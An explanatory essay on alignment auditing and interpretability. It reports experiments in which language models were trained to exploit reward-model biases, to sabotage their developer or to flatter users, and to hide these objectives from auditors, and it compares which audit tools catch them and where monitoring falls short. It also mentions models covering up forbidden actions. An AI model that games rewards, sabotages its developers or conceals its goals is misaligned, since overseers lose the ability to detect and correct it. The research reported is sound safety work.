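The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes observing training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives one reason. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were equally opaque, examining the finished network would reveal no more than testing it, but someone who had watched its training might still know how it worked. According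 to the same post, ARC doesn't yet have a non-trivial example of using such structure that it fully understands.

Another obstacle is that the calculations require an explicit input distribution, and nobody can write one down for the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about these questions by sampling them, because training has shaped the network's weights, but not the questions, to look good to people. The programme also needs a definition of catastrophe, which ARC has hardly worked on recently.

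ARC's question is at the computational level, because it concerns how often the full function produces a certain kind of output. The evidence comes from the weights. ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, which may be as long as the network, so people could learn from a successful estimate what the network does, but not Marr's "why".

### The hidden-objective experiment

Auditing experiments test whether investigators can find a bad behaviour without knowing in advance what to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). A red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The language model's hidden objective was to give answers that the reward model would score highly. The red team also trained it not to reveal this objective.

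Four blue teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The methods available in the experiment included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, but one team had no access to the data.

Three teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively. Only one team lacked the data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

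Training data is evidence about both the network's function and its internals, though it is part of neither. It was probably more revealing here than it would be in practice, because the red team had used invented documents to implant the objective and the auditors could look for them. If a model acquired a bad objective by accident, its training data might not describe that objective.

AI systems have since played the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a further process combined the findings of many agents. Interpretability and data search were both important to its success. The developers had used this game while building the agent, so it may succeed less often on other models.

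A success rate of 42% makes a clean audit weak evidence of safety. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective and that the auditors never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability of a hidden objective falls from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9) ≈ 6%.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has made the same point about interpretability in general. He is optimistic that it can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

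### Later audits

A single model can't show which tools work best in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and was also trained not to confess it. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if at least one of its ten guesses was right.

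| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of its reply, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Changing its activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs. Without the helper model, they were no better than ordinary conversation, so most of the gain came from trying many different prompts.

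Tools that read or change activations helped the auditor with some models and hindered it with others. When Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviour with documents and used the milder of two methods to prevent confession, these tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Making models more "honest" led some of them to confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these.

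One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Through ordinary conversation, an auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. When the auditor could see the model's active features, several of which concerned regulation and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. The features were evidence about the model's behaviour on inputs the auditor hadn't tried, and the model's answers confirmed what the features suggested. However, the auditor did better with two of the tools that use only inputs and outputs, succeeding in 15 runs with each.

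Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that used activations helped the auditor find this behaviour. When the auditor had the model write messages from users, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained.

Internal tools also help more with some behaviours than with others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested three of them on 163 models with planted biases in a medical setting. All three helped auditors find racial bias, but one of them, changing the model's activations, made age bias harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that such results depend on how researchers implanted the behaviour, so they may not apply to behaviours that arise naturally.

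A model that doesn't hide its behaviour is easier to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. The test involved only five models and no concealment, so it provides little evidence about whether auditing would catch a saboteur that tries to avoid detection.

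Internal evidence can also cast doubt on a good test result. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, then check the result by asking questions the model should no longer be able to answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of models before and after unlearning cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. So even when a model answers the test questions wrongly, another prompt might still bring the knowledge back.

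### Where laboratories are investing

In 2025, Amodei argued for ambitious interpretability. He compared asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer may be informative but is obviously unreliable. He wanted an "MRI for AI" that could find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The research he described identifies features and traces the circuits that connect them, so it addresses questions at the algorithmic and implementation levels.

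In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. Progress had been disappointing, and its tools worked poorly on the long reasoning and complicated tasks of current models. The team now starts with a practical problem, tries the simplest method first and measures success on a concrete task. Its main example was the Sonnet 4.5 case, because the researchers exposed the misleading test result with only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model. Many of the team's questions are at the computational level, such as which change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour, but its questions about what caused a behaviour are algorithmic.

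Some researchers still favour detailed work on mechanisms. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls its programme an "ambitious bet". Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field abandoned the study of individual neurons too early. Many neurons in an influential early vision model seemed to respond to unrelated things, and he blames this mainly on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. He reports that with later architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of such a model are easy to interpret. If he is right, implementation-level questions about single units are easier to answer than most researchers assumed. But understanding each neuron still falls short of predicting what billions of connections between them will do on an untried input.

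Anthropic has since also shifted its focus from fully understanding mechanisms to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. What a model was "thinking" when it acted is an algorithmic question, and answering it doesn't require a list of the units involved.

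Tools that use only inputs and outputs may lose some of the advantage they had in *AuditBench* if models write down less of their reasoning. *Pando* (2026) compared such tools with internal methods on models that gave faithful explanations of their behaviour, misleading explanations or none. When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked at least as well as every internal method. When they were misleading or missing, some internal methods predicted behaviour better, especially those that measure how sensitive an answer is to each part of the input. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
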